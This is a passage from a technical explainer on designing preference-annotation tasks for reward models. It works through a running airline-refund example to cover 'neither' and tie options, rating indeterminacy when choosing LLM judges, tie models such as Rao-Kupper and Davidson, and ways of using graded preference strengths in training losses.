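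An option to reject both answers can also hide which one the annotator prefers. An annotator may think that both refund explanations are too poor to send, but that B is dangerous and A only incomplete. A single click can't record both judgments. *Llama 2* avoided this by asking about safety separately from the preference. In 18% of the pairs in its safety data, the preferred output was safe and the other was not; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. If a single question had offered "both unsafe" as an answer, choosing it would have left about a third of the pairs without a recorded preference. Asking separately kept those preferences and also showed how often the models failed.

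### Letting annotators name the criterion

Adding options does not help an annotator who is torn because A is better in one way and B in another. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which annotators watch two recordings of a robot, name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and pick a winner on each. For the refund pair, an annotator might write "says what to do next" and choose A, then write "kindness" and choose B.

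The reward model takes the name of the quality as an input and learns from every comparison:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner on k | k) − r(loser on k | k))

where k runs over the qualities that the annotator named. A and B can both win, because the reward for kindness does not have to match the reward for clear instructions. The reward model starts from a pretrained model that already understands language, so "fast" and "efficient" can share what it learns even though different people wrote them.

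Across four real and two simulated tasks, robots that Torne and colleagues trained this way did 38 percentage points better than robots trained on overall preferences or simple success labels. The gain can't be credited to the labels alone, because the method also trains the robot on several rewards at once instead of combining them into one. The tasks included folding shorts and setting a table, where an annotator can see most of what matters, whereas nobody can tell from a refund explanation alone whether the deadline in it is correct.

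Open criteria share a weakness of open survey questions, which is that people don't mention everything they value. More people valued thinking for oneself than the 4.6% who mentioned it. Similarly, an annotator who doesn't write "correct" may have taken correctness for granted, so the developer can't treat an unnamed quality as unimportant. Annotators also still face a forced choice on each named quality. Trade-offs remain as well, because someone has to choose which qualities to train on. Torne and colleagues suggest selecting representative ones by hand or with automatic summaries.

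Schuman and Presser recommended using open questions to find out which categories a closed question should list. Open criteria for text seem most useful for the same purpose. Thirty annotators could name their own criteria in a pilot, and the developer could then turn the common ones into fixed questions or rules in the definition.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Forced choice loses information even when annotators know the subject and read carefully, because an annotator may think two of the answers are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects developers who use human ratings to choose an AI judge. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), sets out the theory.

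Instead of forcing raters to choose one option, a study can let them tick every option they find reasonable. The ticked options are the rater's response set. For a question with the options Yes and No, the possible response sets are only Yes, only No, and both. Forced choice allows only two answers, so a rater who finds both options reasonable has to pick one.

Suppose 100 people judge whether an airline output is good enough to send. Forty think that only Yes is reasonable, 20 think that only No is, and 40 could defend either. If a share q of the last group clicks Yes when they have to choose, then

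share clicking Yes = 1 × 40% + 0 × 20% + q × 40%

share clicking No = 0 × 40% + 1 × 20% + (1 − q) × 40%

The multipliers form a matrix that Guerdan and colleagues call F, with one row for each answer and one column for each response set. Their full model also has a matrix E for slips of attention, which the example leaves out. In the full model, the observed shares equal F × E × the true shares of the response sets.

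| Of the 40 who could defend either answer | Forced choice: Yes | Forced choice: No | Find Yes reasonable | Find No reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None click Yes | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Half click Yes | 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| All click Yes | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% |

Nobody's opinion changes from row to row, but the output loses the vote in the first row and wins it by four to one in the last. An equally serious problem is that different opinions can produce the same result. A result of 60% Yes fits the middle row, but it also fits a population in which 60 people accept only Yes and 40 accept only No. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many mixtures of response sets can produce the same forced-choice result, so collecting more forced choices doesn't show which mixture is the true one.

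The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. If 40% of annotators think that only "A is better" is defensible, 20% only "B is better", and 40% either, a reward model could learn any reward gap (A minus B) from −0.41 to 1.39, depending on how the last group chooses. If they settle the choice by picking the longer output, the model learns to reward length, even though they don't prefer longer outputs.

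This matters for choosing an AI judge. Suppose the 40 people who find both answers reasonable all click Yes, and the airline holds back any output that at least half of raters could reasonably reject. Sixty percent find No reasonable, so the airline should hold this output back. Judge 1 has the same mixture of response sets as the people, but clicks No when it finds both answers reasonable. Judge 2 finds only Yes reasonable 80% of the time and only No reasonable 20% of the time.

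| | Forced choice: Yes | Finds No reasonable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 60% | Hold back |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 60% | Hold back |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 20% | Send |

A developer who compares forced choices would pick judge 2, which matches the people perfectly and makes the wrong decision.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this problem in 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering qualities such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked each language model to judge every item ten times in each format. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume what the human response sets would have been. They expressed the assumption as a single number, the chance that someone who gave the negative answer also found the positive one reasonable. That number is 50% in the middle row of the first table, since 20 of the 40 people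 who clicked No could have defended Yes. They varied this number for people across the range they had measured in the models.

This number varied widely between models, from 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. For each assumed human value, the researchers picked the model that agreed best with people on some standard measure, then tested how well it filtered outputs and estimated how many outputs have a given property. In the final version of the paper, with nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

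That 31% is the worst case, and the standard methods sometimes did no harm. On one dataset of sentence pairs, a common agreement measure led to the same choice of judge as a direct test of the estimates. On summary fluency, another measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error grew even under the assumption that people had only one reasonable answer, because the models had more than one.

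The study's main weakness is that no person gave a response set, so it had to assume how often people find two answers reasonable and how they choose between them. The study also assumes that everyone with the same response set chooses in the same way on a given item, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. A strict annotator and a lenient one might choose different answers when both seem reasonable. The models in the experiment are now old, but the arithmetic behind the result doesn't depend on which models are used.

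The best remedy that Guerdan and colleagues propose is to give raters an option for when both answers are reasonable. A Yes/No question gets a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it in those cases, and a comparison can include a tie option. If the options can't change, raters can tick every reasonable answer, and the developer compares the share of people who ticked each option with the judge's share. When forced choices already exist, about 100 ratings in both formats are enough to estimate F and choose judges almost as well as with complete information. If those ratings can't be collected, comparing the full distributions of human and judge answers works better than comparing majority votes. The measure that did best, one direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, came close to the response-set method until the assumed human number reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

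Response sets have their own measurement problems. Annotators have to decide what counts as "reasonable", and a generous person will tick more boxes than a strict one. Ticking both boxes also lets annotators avoid a hard decision, as "unsure" did in the household surveys. Guerdan and colleagues expect the format to take more effort and cost more per rating. Using it on a sample of a few hundred pairs seems more sensible than using it throughout, at least until someone has measured how often people give the same response set when asked twice.

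### When the learner assumes the wrong options

A choice has meaning only in relation to the alternatives. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make this explicit with one formula for many kinds of human feedback:

P(c) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′))

This is the choice rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize, and β again sets how reliably people pick the better option. The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, and r(c) is the expected reward of whatever option c stands for. Jeon and colleagues call what an option stands for its grounding. For example, the grounding of "A is better" is output A.

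The formula can also use "neither" if the developer decides what it stands for. Suppose choosing "neither" means handing the passenger to a human agent, which has a reward of 0. The table uses β = 1.

| Reward of A | Reward of B | A | B | Neither | A's share when annotators choose A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 62% | 23% | 15% | 73% |
| −0.6 | −1.6 | 31% | 12% | 57% | 73% |

A pairwise loss uses only the last column, so it treats the two rows as identical. A learner that also accounts for the third option can infer that the outputs in the second row are worse than handing over. Offering "neither" gives the reward scale a zero point, which ordinary comparisons lack.

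However, the learner's assumption about which options the annotator had must be correct. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classify the ways this assumption can be wrong and study their effects. Some errors neither help nor hurt on average, but others are extremely harmful and can lead the learner to infer the opposite of the truth.

Deleting the "neither" answers and treating the rest as a forced choice is one of the milder errors. The developer loses the zero point, along with 15% of the labels in the first row and 57% in the second. But according to the formula, A's share of the remaining answers is still 73%, so the reward gap comes out right. This holds only if "neither" takes votes from A and B in proportion to their shares. Dhar and Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, found that when shoppers could decline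 to buy, options that were average in every respect lost more than their share. If annotators behave like shoppers, deleting "neither" will make safe, middling outputs look worse than they would in a real forced choice.

The opposite error is much worse. Suppose that A and B have rewards of −1 and −3, so both are worse than handing over to a human agent, and that annotators have to pick one. They choose A 88% of the time, although 71% of them would have chosen "neither" if it had been offered. Fitting a model as though "neither" had been available treats it as an option that nobody chose, so the model rates both outputs as much better than a human agent. A developer makes this mistake by merging an older forced-choice dataset with a newer one that offers "neither" and fitting the three-option formula to both.

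Even when a dataset offers a "neither" button, annotators may not treat it as an option, because they overlook it or think that using it too often will count against them. A few control pairs in which both outputs are clearly useless will reveal this. If annotators rarely click "neither" on those pairs, the lack of "neither" labels elsewhere is no evidence that at least one output was acceptable.

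### Options for the airline task

Asking two questions about each pair suits the airline definition better than asking one question with many answer options. As before, the suggested wording is untested.

1. "Which output is more helpful by the definition?" Annotators choose "A", "B" or "I can't judge this pair", together with a tie option if the developer decides to allow one. Those who can't judge pick a reason: they don't know the rules that apply, they can't tell what the passenger is asking, or an output is incomplete.
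2. "Is the output you chose good enough to send?" Annotators choose "Yes", "No" or "I could defend either answer". After a tie, they answer for both outputs.

The first question records a preference even when both outputs are bad, and the second records absolute quality separately. One extra click usually covers both outputs, because if the better one is not good enough, the other isn't either. On perhaps 200 pairs, the developer can also ask annotators to tick every answer to the first question that they find reasonable. This shows how many of the clicks on A or B came from people who also found the other answer reasonable.

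Each row of the dataset should store the list of options the annotator saw. If the developer adds or removes a button halfway through the project, the labels from before and after the change come from different choice sets, and readers can't tell from the clicks alone which set each label came from.

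## Deciding whether to allow ties

The first question in the airline task doesn't specify whether annotators may answer that the two outputs are about equally helpful. If ties are allowed, the developer has to decide how to handle them, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them zero probability. Otherwise, annotators who find the outputs about equally helpful have to choose A or B, and the developer trains the reward model on those votes like any others.

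### Two models of a tie

In 1967, Rao and Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model. Their annotator perceives the reward gap with some random error and calls a tie when the perceived difference is too small. Write Δ for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). Then

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The threshold is log θ. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. When the outputs are equally good, the share of ties is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one third for θ = 2 and two thirds for θ = 5.

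Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, he wanted to keep the Luce-Shepard choice rule behind the Bradley-Terry model, which the Rao-Kupper model breaks. Davidson made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(A wins) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + 1 + ν e^(Δ/2))

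P(tie) = ν e^(Δ/2) / (e^Δ + 1 + ν e^(Δ/2))

The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that its value will differ between applications. The table uses θ = 2 and ν = 1, so that both models predict the same share of ties for equal outputs.

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
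| 1 | 57.6% / 26.9% / 15.5% | 50.6% / 30.7% / 18.6% |
| 3 | 91% / 7% / 2% | 79% / 18% / 4% |

The models also make different predictions for the annotators who pick a winner. With a gap of 1, Davidson's model predicts that 73% of them choose A, the same as Bradley-Terry, while the Rao-Kupper model predicts 79%. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the structure of Davidson's model as a gate, where one part determines whether there is a tie and another determines the winner. In the Rao-Kupper model, the threshold affects both.

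### How forcing a choice shrinks the gap

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, ask what happens when annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but the task offers no tie. They assume that an annotator who would have called a tie picks either output with equal probability. Half of the ties then go to each side:

P(annotator picks A) = P(A wins) + ½ P(tie)

Given enough labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model matches this share. The gap it learns is therefore the logarithm of the odds of picking A over picking B. Substituting the Rao-Kupper formulas and simplifying gives

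learned gap = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

If θ is above 1, then 1 + θ² is larger than 2θ, so for any positive gap the fraction is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. The learned gap is therefore too small, by at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ).

If θ = 2 and the true gap is 1, then with a tie option, A wins 57.6% of the labels, B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties. Without a tie option, each output gains half of the ties, so A gets 71.0% and B gets 29.0%. The learned gap is then log(0.710/0.290), or 0.90.

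| True gap | Learned gap, θ = 2 | Learned gap, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 3.08 |

Small gaps shrink the most in proportion to their size, unlike when labels are flipped at random. The outputs stay in the same order, and at θ = 2 the shrinkage is modest. The amount of shrinkage also depends on the model of ties. If annotators followed Davidson's model with ν = 1 and broke their ties at random, a true gap of 1 would shrink to 0.66.

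### Do annotators break ties at random?

The assumption of random tie-breaking fits poorly with the Rao-Kupper model, in which annotators perceive a difference but call a tie when it falls below a threshold. If the task forces them to choose, they could go by that faint impression. The share choosing A would then be σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the learned gap would be exactly right. With θ = 2 and a true gap of 1, this happens if would-be tie voters pick A 58% of the time. The learned gap shrinks to 0.90 only because random tie-breaking assumes they pick A 50% of the time.

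Annotators might also break ties using a feature unrelated to quality, such as length. In an example with invented numbers, θ = 2 and two outputs are equally good, so one third of annotators would call a tie. If 80% of that third choose the longer output instead, it gets 33.3% + 26.7% = 60% of the labels, and the reward model learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in its favour.

The same habit of favouring longer outputs also distorts the learned reward gap when one output is really better. If the true gap is 1, the learned gap is 1.33 when the better output is longer and 0.53 when it is shorter. Length therefore shifts the learned gap by about 0.4 in either direction. A tie option would remove that effect in this example, because the annotators who cared about length would have recorded ties and the others would have split evenly. How strongly real annotators favour length has to be measured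 from the finished labels.

The training experiments by Liu and colleagues can't show how people break ties, because the ties were labeled by two language models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b. Each model judged whether the two outputs in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama3-70b labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2-72b labeled 3,553. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human-labeled ties as the main limitation of their work, and explain that such datasets are scarce and expensive to collect.

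They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on mixtures of tied and decided pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a version that uses the Rao-Kupper model. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties rose. But ordinary DPO had to treat every tied pair as if it had a winner, and no version left the ties out. They also set θ to 5, which predicts ties on 8% of pairs even when the reward gap is 4, so this setting doesn't match labels with ties on at most 2.2% of pairs.

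In another experiment, Liu and colleagues corrected for the shrinkage while training on the ordinary HH-RLHF labels. A very small model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. All four accuracies they report match multiples of 1/240 after rounding, which suggests that the test used about 240 pairs. If so, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

### The case for forcing a choice

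A tie option gives annotators an easy way to avoid effort, as "no opinion" options did in the household surveys. It can also reduce the amount of usable data. If 30% of labels are ties and the developer discards them all, each usable label costs 43% more.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left out the option "equally good" to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. One of their results seems to support this. The same annotators had also rated each output separately, and on 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they still consistently preferred one output when comparing the two.

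Part of that consistency could come from keeping only the three most similar of three to five answers, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. Suppose no annotator sees a difference and each guesses which output is slightly better. With five annotators, at least three must guess the same way, so the three most similar answers are always unanimous. This happens 62.5% of the time with four annotators and 25% of the time with three. A pair that annotators can't tell apart can therefore enter the dataset as a consistent preference.

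Forcing a choice did not save all of the data either. Wang and colleagues excluded 22% of the pairs from training because the annotators disagreed and their answers averaged to zero. They might have lost these pairs with a tie option too, but the forced choice did not show which ones the annotators had found equal.

Another objection to allowing ties is that they can bias the results. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, advise against a "no preference" option in studies of image quality. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers chose "no preference" when the difference between two images fell below a personal threshold, and counted each such answer as half a vote for each image. The confidence intervals became narrower, but the estimated differences were always too small, and the bias outweighed the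 gain in precision.

Counting a tie as half a vote for each side has the same effect on average as tossing a coin, so this bias comes from the same arithmetic as the shrinkage in Liu and colleagues. The two papers nevertheless reach opposite conclusions about forcing a choice. Liu and colleagues assume that people who would have reported a tie choose at random when forced, so they attribute the shrinkage to the forced choice. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulate forced observers who act on whatever difference they perceive, so in their simulations the half-votes cause the bias and forcing a choice does not. Neither paper tested which assumption holds for people. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say that an explicit model of ties could remove the bias, but fitting it would require extra data on how often people say "no preference" when the two items are identical.

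### What a tie means

A Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0 both when several annotators all answer "tie" and when half choose A and half choose B, even though the annotators agree that neither output is better in the first case and disagree in the second. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which defends disagreement between annotators as information, argues that it must be separated from shared indifference and that ties are not noise either. It also distinguishes options that are roughly equivalent from options that are incomparable. An annotator without a definition might find the refund explanation and the sympathetic output incomparable and record a tie, even though the outputs are nothing alike.

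Both tie models assume that annotators call more ties when the gap is small. Two studies of Chatbot Arena votes seem to have conflicting results on this.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a draw between two chatbots means they are equally good. They used three sets of votes, the largest with 106,000, in which 30 to 40% were draws. Rating systems such as Elo normally move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. Skipping those updates improved predictions of the next vote by a relative 1 to 3%, even though the predicted votes still included draws. In one case, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

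They also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 users' queries from 0 to 5. Draws were more likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty (a risk ratio of 1.37) and on those rated 0 for subjectivity (1.35). The difference between the chatbots' ratings hardly affected how likely a draw was. Draws were slightly rarer only among the 10% of votes with the largest differences, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

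In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found a much clearer link between ties and how closely matched two chatbots were. For each pair with at least 200 decided votes, Lee calculated the share of ties and the margin, which is how far the winner's share of decided votes was above 50%. The correlation between the two was −0.575. The median share of ties was 11.4% overall, but 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 10 points or less.

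The studies measure different things. Tang and colleagues examine whether a single vote is a draw, which depends heavily on the user's query. Lee averages hundreds of votes for each pair of chatbots, so differences between queries largely cancel out and the effect of how closely matched the chatbots are is easier to see. Lee's figures suggest that the share of ties has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across pairs, while a single vote, counted as 100 for a tie and 0 otherwise, has one of about 33. A correlation of −0.575 across pairs would then correspond to only about −0.15 across votes.

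Averaging doesn't fully explain the difference. In Lee's data, closely matched pairs had 1.85 times the typical share of ties, and a similar ratio should appear in single votes. Tang and colleagues found ratios near 1, possibly because they used the chatbots' overall ratings, which measure closeness less directly than head-to-head results do. They may also have counted different votes as draws. Their share of draws is about three times Lee's median, and "both are bad" votes could account for some of that gap. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference in size remains unexplained.

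For a reward model, how close two outputs are in quality matters more than how close the two chatbots are. If a strong chatbot and a weak one both answer an easy question correctly, the tie is misleading evidence about the chatbots, and a leaderboard may do well to ignore it. But the tie is good evidence that the two outputs deserve similar rewards, so the advice to ignore ties doesn't apply to training data.

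The results of Tang and colleagues cast doubt on using one θ for every prompt. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* when they fitted both tie models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, 20.4% of which were ties. With a single tie parameter, the models' errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs of chatbots cut the errors about a hundredfold. The version they used for ranking had 20 tie parameters for each of 129 chatbots, so a close fit is not surprising. The choice of tie model affected the rankings much less than the fit.

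### What to do with the ties

The developer can drop the ties, count each one as half a win for each output, or fit a model that includes ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists another standard treatment, counting a tie as a full win for each output, but this makes a tie count twice as much as a decided label.

Suppose 100 annotators judge each of two airline pairs. On the first pair, 50 choose A, 30 call a tie and 20 choose B. On the second, 20 choose A, 72 call a tie and 8 choose B.

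| Treatment | Gap for the first pair | Gap for the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Half a win each | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Rao-Kupper, one θ for both pairs | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Davidson, one ν for both pairs | 1.34 | 0.52 |

The treatments use somewhat different scales, so the useful comparison is between the two pairs within a row. Dropping the ties makes the pairs look identical, because A beats B five to two in each. Under every other treatment, the gap is much smaller for the second pair.

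They can do so only by assuming that a tie means the same thing on both pairs. If the developer let ν differ between the pairs, Davidson's model would fit the data perfectly and return 0.92 for both, as dropping the ties does. The smaller gap is right if the second pair has many ties because the outputs are nearly equal, but 0.92 may be closer to the truth if both outputs are long and the annotators gave up. Neither model fits well here with a shared parameter; the Rao-Kupper model, for example, predicts 47% and 54% ties instead of 30% and 72%.

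Dropping ties is defensible when they reflect the annotators' effort or knowledge more than the outputs, or when only the direction of the preference matters. It gives the right gap if Davidson's model describes the annotators. If the Rao-Kupper model describes them instead, dropping ties makes the gaps too large. For example, with θ = 2, a true gap of 1 becomes 1.31.

Lee drops ties when testing which of two chatbots people prefer, and calls this the best case because counting each tie as half a vote for each chatbot reduces the margin. At the tenth percentile of chatbot pairs, the margin fell from 0.133 to 0.105 with half-votes, and to 0.093 when every tie counted against one chatbot. (The paper's main results give 0.082 for what appears to be the same quantity as the 0.133, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than the exact figures.) Lee concludes that half-votes require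 more judgements, but this is true only if the test treats them as ordinary votes. If 20% of votes are ties and the margin among the rest is 0.10, Lee's rule of thumb gives 263 decided votes for a reliable test, or 329 votes in total. Half-votes cut the margin to 0.08, for which the same rule gives 411 votes. But half-votes also vary less than full votes, and accounting for this brings the total back to 329.

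Dropping tied pairs from the training data can lead a model to assign very different rewards to outputs of nearly equal quality. Chen and colleagues trained translation models with DPO on clear pairs alone, then measured the reward gaps within new pairs of nearly equal quality. The gaps averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13, so many were large, in both directions. Adding tied pairs and using the Rao-Kupper loss reduced the standard deviation to 1.3.

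Translation quality was about the same either way, but the tie-aware models stayed closer to their starting point. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one translation in each pair labelled the winner, made the translations worse. The researchers scored 32 translations of each sentence with an automatic metric and treated the two with the closest scores as a tie, so ties from human annotators are probably messier.

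**Half a win each** turns a tie into a training target of 50%, with the loss

loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

The loss on a tie is lowest when the two outputs have equal rewards, so every tie pulls their rewards together. This treatment is defensible when annotators choose a tie because they have read both outputs and found them equal, and when the developer cares more about the order of outputs than the size of the gaps between them. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that giving two points for a win and one for a tie produces the same ranking as Davidson's model in a tournament where every pair of players meets equally often. Preference datasets don't meet that condition, since most outputs appear in only one comparison.

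**An explicit model** of ties is worth the effort when ties are common, the size of the gaps matters and the developer can check how the tendency to call ties varies between annotators and prompts. Without that check, it may be no better than the simpler treatments. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* compared the treatments on results from machine learning algorithms and found that Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than the simpler ones, which the paper calls unexpected.

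### A tie option for the airline task

The airline definition ranks its criteria, so an annotator who finds one output more complete and the other clearer has a rule for choosing. Ties should therefore be rarer than when annotators are only asked which output is better, and the remaining ties should mostly mean that the outputs are equal. This is a reason to offer a tie option, worded as "About equally helpful by the definition" and separate from "I can't judge this pair".

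When an annotator calls a tie in the pilot, the developer can use a second screen to ask which output she would pick if she had to. For pairs where the author of the definition has already chosen the better output, the developer can then check whether these forced choices match the author's more often than chance. About 300 such choices are enough to distinguish 58% agreement from 50%.

If annotators pick the better output clearly more often than chance and length doesn't predict their choices, forcing a choice in the main collection will do little harm and will yield more usable labels. If they mostly pick the longer output, the developer should keep the tie option and train on the ties. It also helps to record the time spent on each pair, because ties entered within a few seconds, or mainly towards the end of a session, are better dropped than counted as evidence that two outputs are equal.

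## Recording how strong a preference is

An annotator who chooses the refund explanation over the sympathetic output might find it slightly better or much better. Many preference tasks ask annotators to grade this difference when they choose. Grading adds little work, but annotators can mean different things by the same grade, and a developer has to know what they mean before using the grades in training.

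### What "much better" can mean

A grade can record how large the difference in quality is, how confident the annotator is, or how many other people would agree. These usually go together, but not always. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of outputs that differ by a spelling mistake, an annotator can be certain which is better and expect nearly everyone to agree, although the difference is tiny. If response A explains a refund and response B offers comfort, an annotator who prefers A might see a huge difference and still expect many people to choose B.

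Each meaning leads to a different loss. Write Δ for the reward gap r(chosen) − r(rejected).

Suppose annotators perceive the difference in quality between two responses with some random error, and give a grade of at least "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds a cut-off m. *GaugeVLM* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, uses this reasoning to derive the probability of such a grade as σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the actual difference in quality and σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model when m is 0. The matching loss subtracts m from Δ as a margin.

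If the grade records confidence, the annotator's choice depends more reliably on the reward gap Δ when she is sure. The probability of her choice becomes σ(βΔ), with a larger β for confident labels. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods typically use one β and so treat all annotations as equally confident. A simpler approach is to count confident labels several times, which multiplies their loss by a weight. When the gap is near 0, a weight of 3 and a β of 3 have the same effect on training, but at larger gaps the weight has a stronger effect.

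If the grade estimates the share of people who would agree, the developer can train the model to predict that share (a soft target) instead of a certain win.

### Four ways to use a grade

The simplest treatment ignores the grade and keeps the direction:

loss = −log σ(Δ)

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four grades of preference strength for its Llama 3 models, treated the two strongest as the same and discarded the weaker preferences.

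*Llama 2* (2023) adds a margin, which is larger for stronger grades:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Wang and colleagues introduced a weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better":

loss = −m log σ(Δ)

A soft target p splits the loss between the two directions:

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

The table applies all four to the refund pair, with margins and weights of 1 and 3 and soft targets of 0.75 and 0.95. The middle columns give the loss when the learned gap is 1. The last two columns give the gap that training would converge to if 73% of annotators chose A, 27% chose B, and all of them used the same grade.

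| Treatment | Loss, "slightly better" | Loss, "much better" | Final gap, all "slightly" | Final gap, all "much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the grade | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 1.65 | 3.54 |
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft target | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Adding a margin widens the gap between the two responses' learned scores, which is right only if the grade measures quality. Weighting votes by grade changes the learned gap only when the two sides use different grades. Suppose 40% of annotators find A much better, 60% find B slightly better, and these grades have weights of 3 and 1. The weighted votes are then 1.2 to 0.6, and the model learns a gap of 0.69 in favour of A, even though most annotators preferred B, because the minority chose the stronger grade.

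The soft target shrinks the gap because the annotators in this example report their own mild preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues instead propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that output. Their method assumes that the resulting numbers equal the true share on average. An annotator who prefers B but knows that most people prefer A would have to answer "A", so she would be answering the forecasting question described earlier rather than reporting her own preference.

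### Choosing the numbers

A grade's meaning does not determine its margin or weight. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the grades equally by default. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that another project, INF-ORM, used 1, 3 and 10 for the same three grades that Wang and colleagues weighted 1, 2 and 3. The paper calls these numbers margins, but its formula multiplies the loss by them, so they act as weights. A developer copying a method should therefore check the formula.

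Meta's tests in *Llama 2* used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades of preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Adding the margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs with the strongest grade but lowered it from 54.5% to 54.3% on pairs with the weakest. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%. The margins also pushed reward scores toward two extremes, and *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution.

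The scores become extreme partly because a margin sets a minimum for the gap but no maximum. *APLOT* (2025) shows that the loss's pressure to widen the gap weakens once the gap exceeds the margin, but never reverses. A pair labelled "slightly better" could end up with a gap of 10 and add almost nothing to the loss.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, fix this by learning the cut-offs between grades from the data. If "slightly better" covers perceived differences from c₁ to c₂, its probability is

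P(slightly better) = σ(c₂ − Δ) − σ(c₁ − Δ)

With cut-offs at 0 and 1.5, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.75 and rises on either side. When the model fits every label, the rewards and cut-offs can grow together without limit, so training needs a penalty to stop them. Afsharrad and colleagues criticize margins, weights and soft targets for having no model of how people choose grades. That seems too harsh on margins, given the derivation in *GaugeVLM*, but their criticism of hand-picked numbers is fair.

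Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time on held-out data. For comparison, guessing "equal" for every pair in *HelpSteer2-Preference* would be within one level 55% of the time.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is useful for comparing these losses because it has graded comparisons and separate ratings for the same outputs. Annotators hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, first rated each output on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then chose one of three grades of preference for either output, or "neither", and wrote a justification.

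The guidelines define the grades mainly by quality:

- "Slightly better" means that the difference is minor or a matter of personal preference, with no difference in correctness or in how well the outputs follow instructions.
- "Better" means that one output is clearly better but the other is usually still appropriate.
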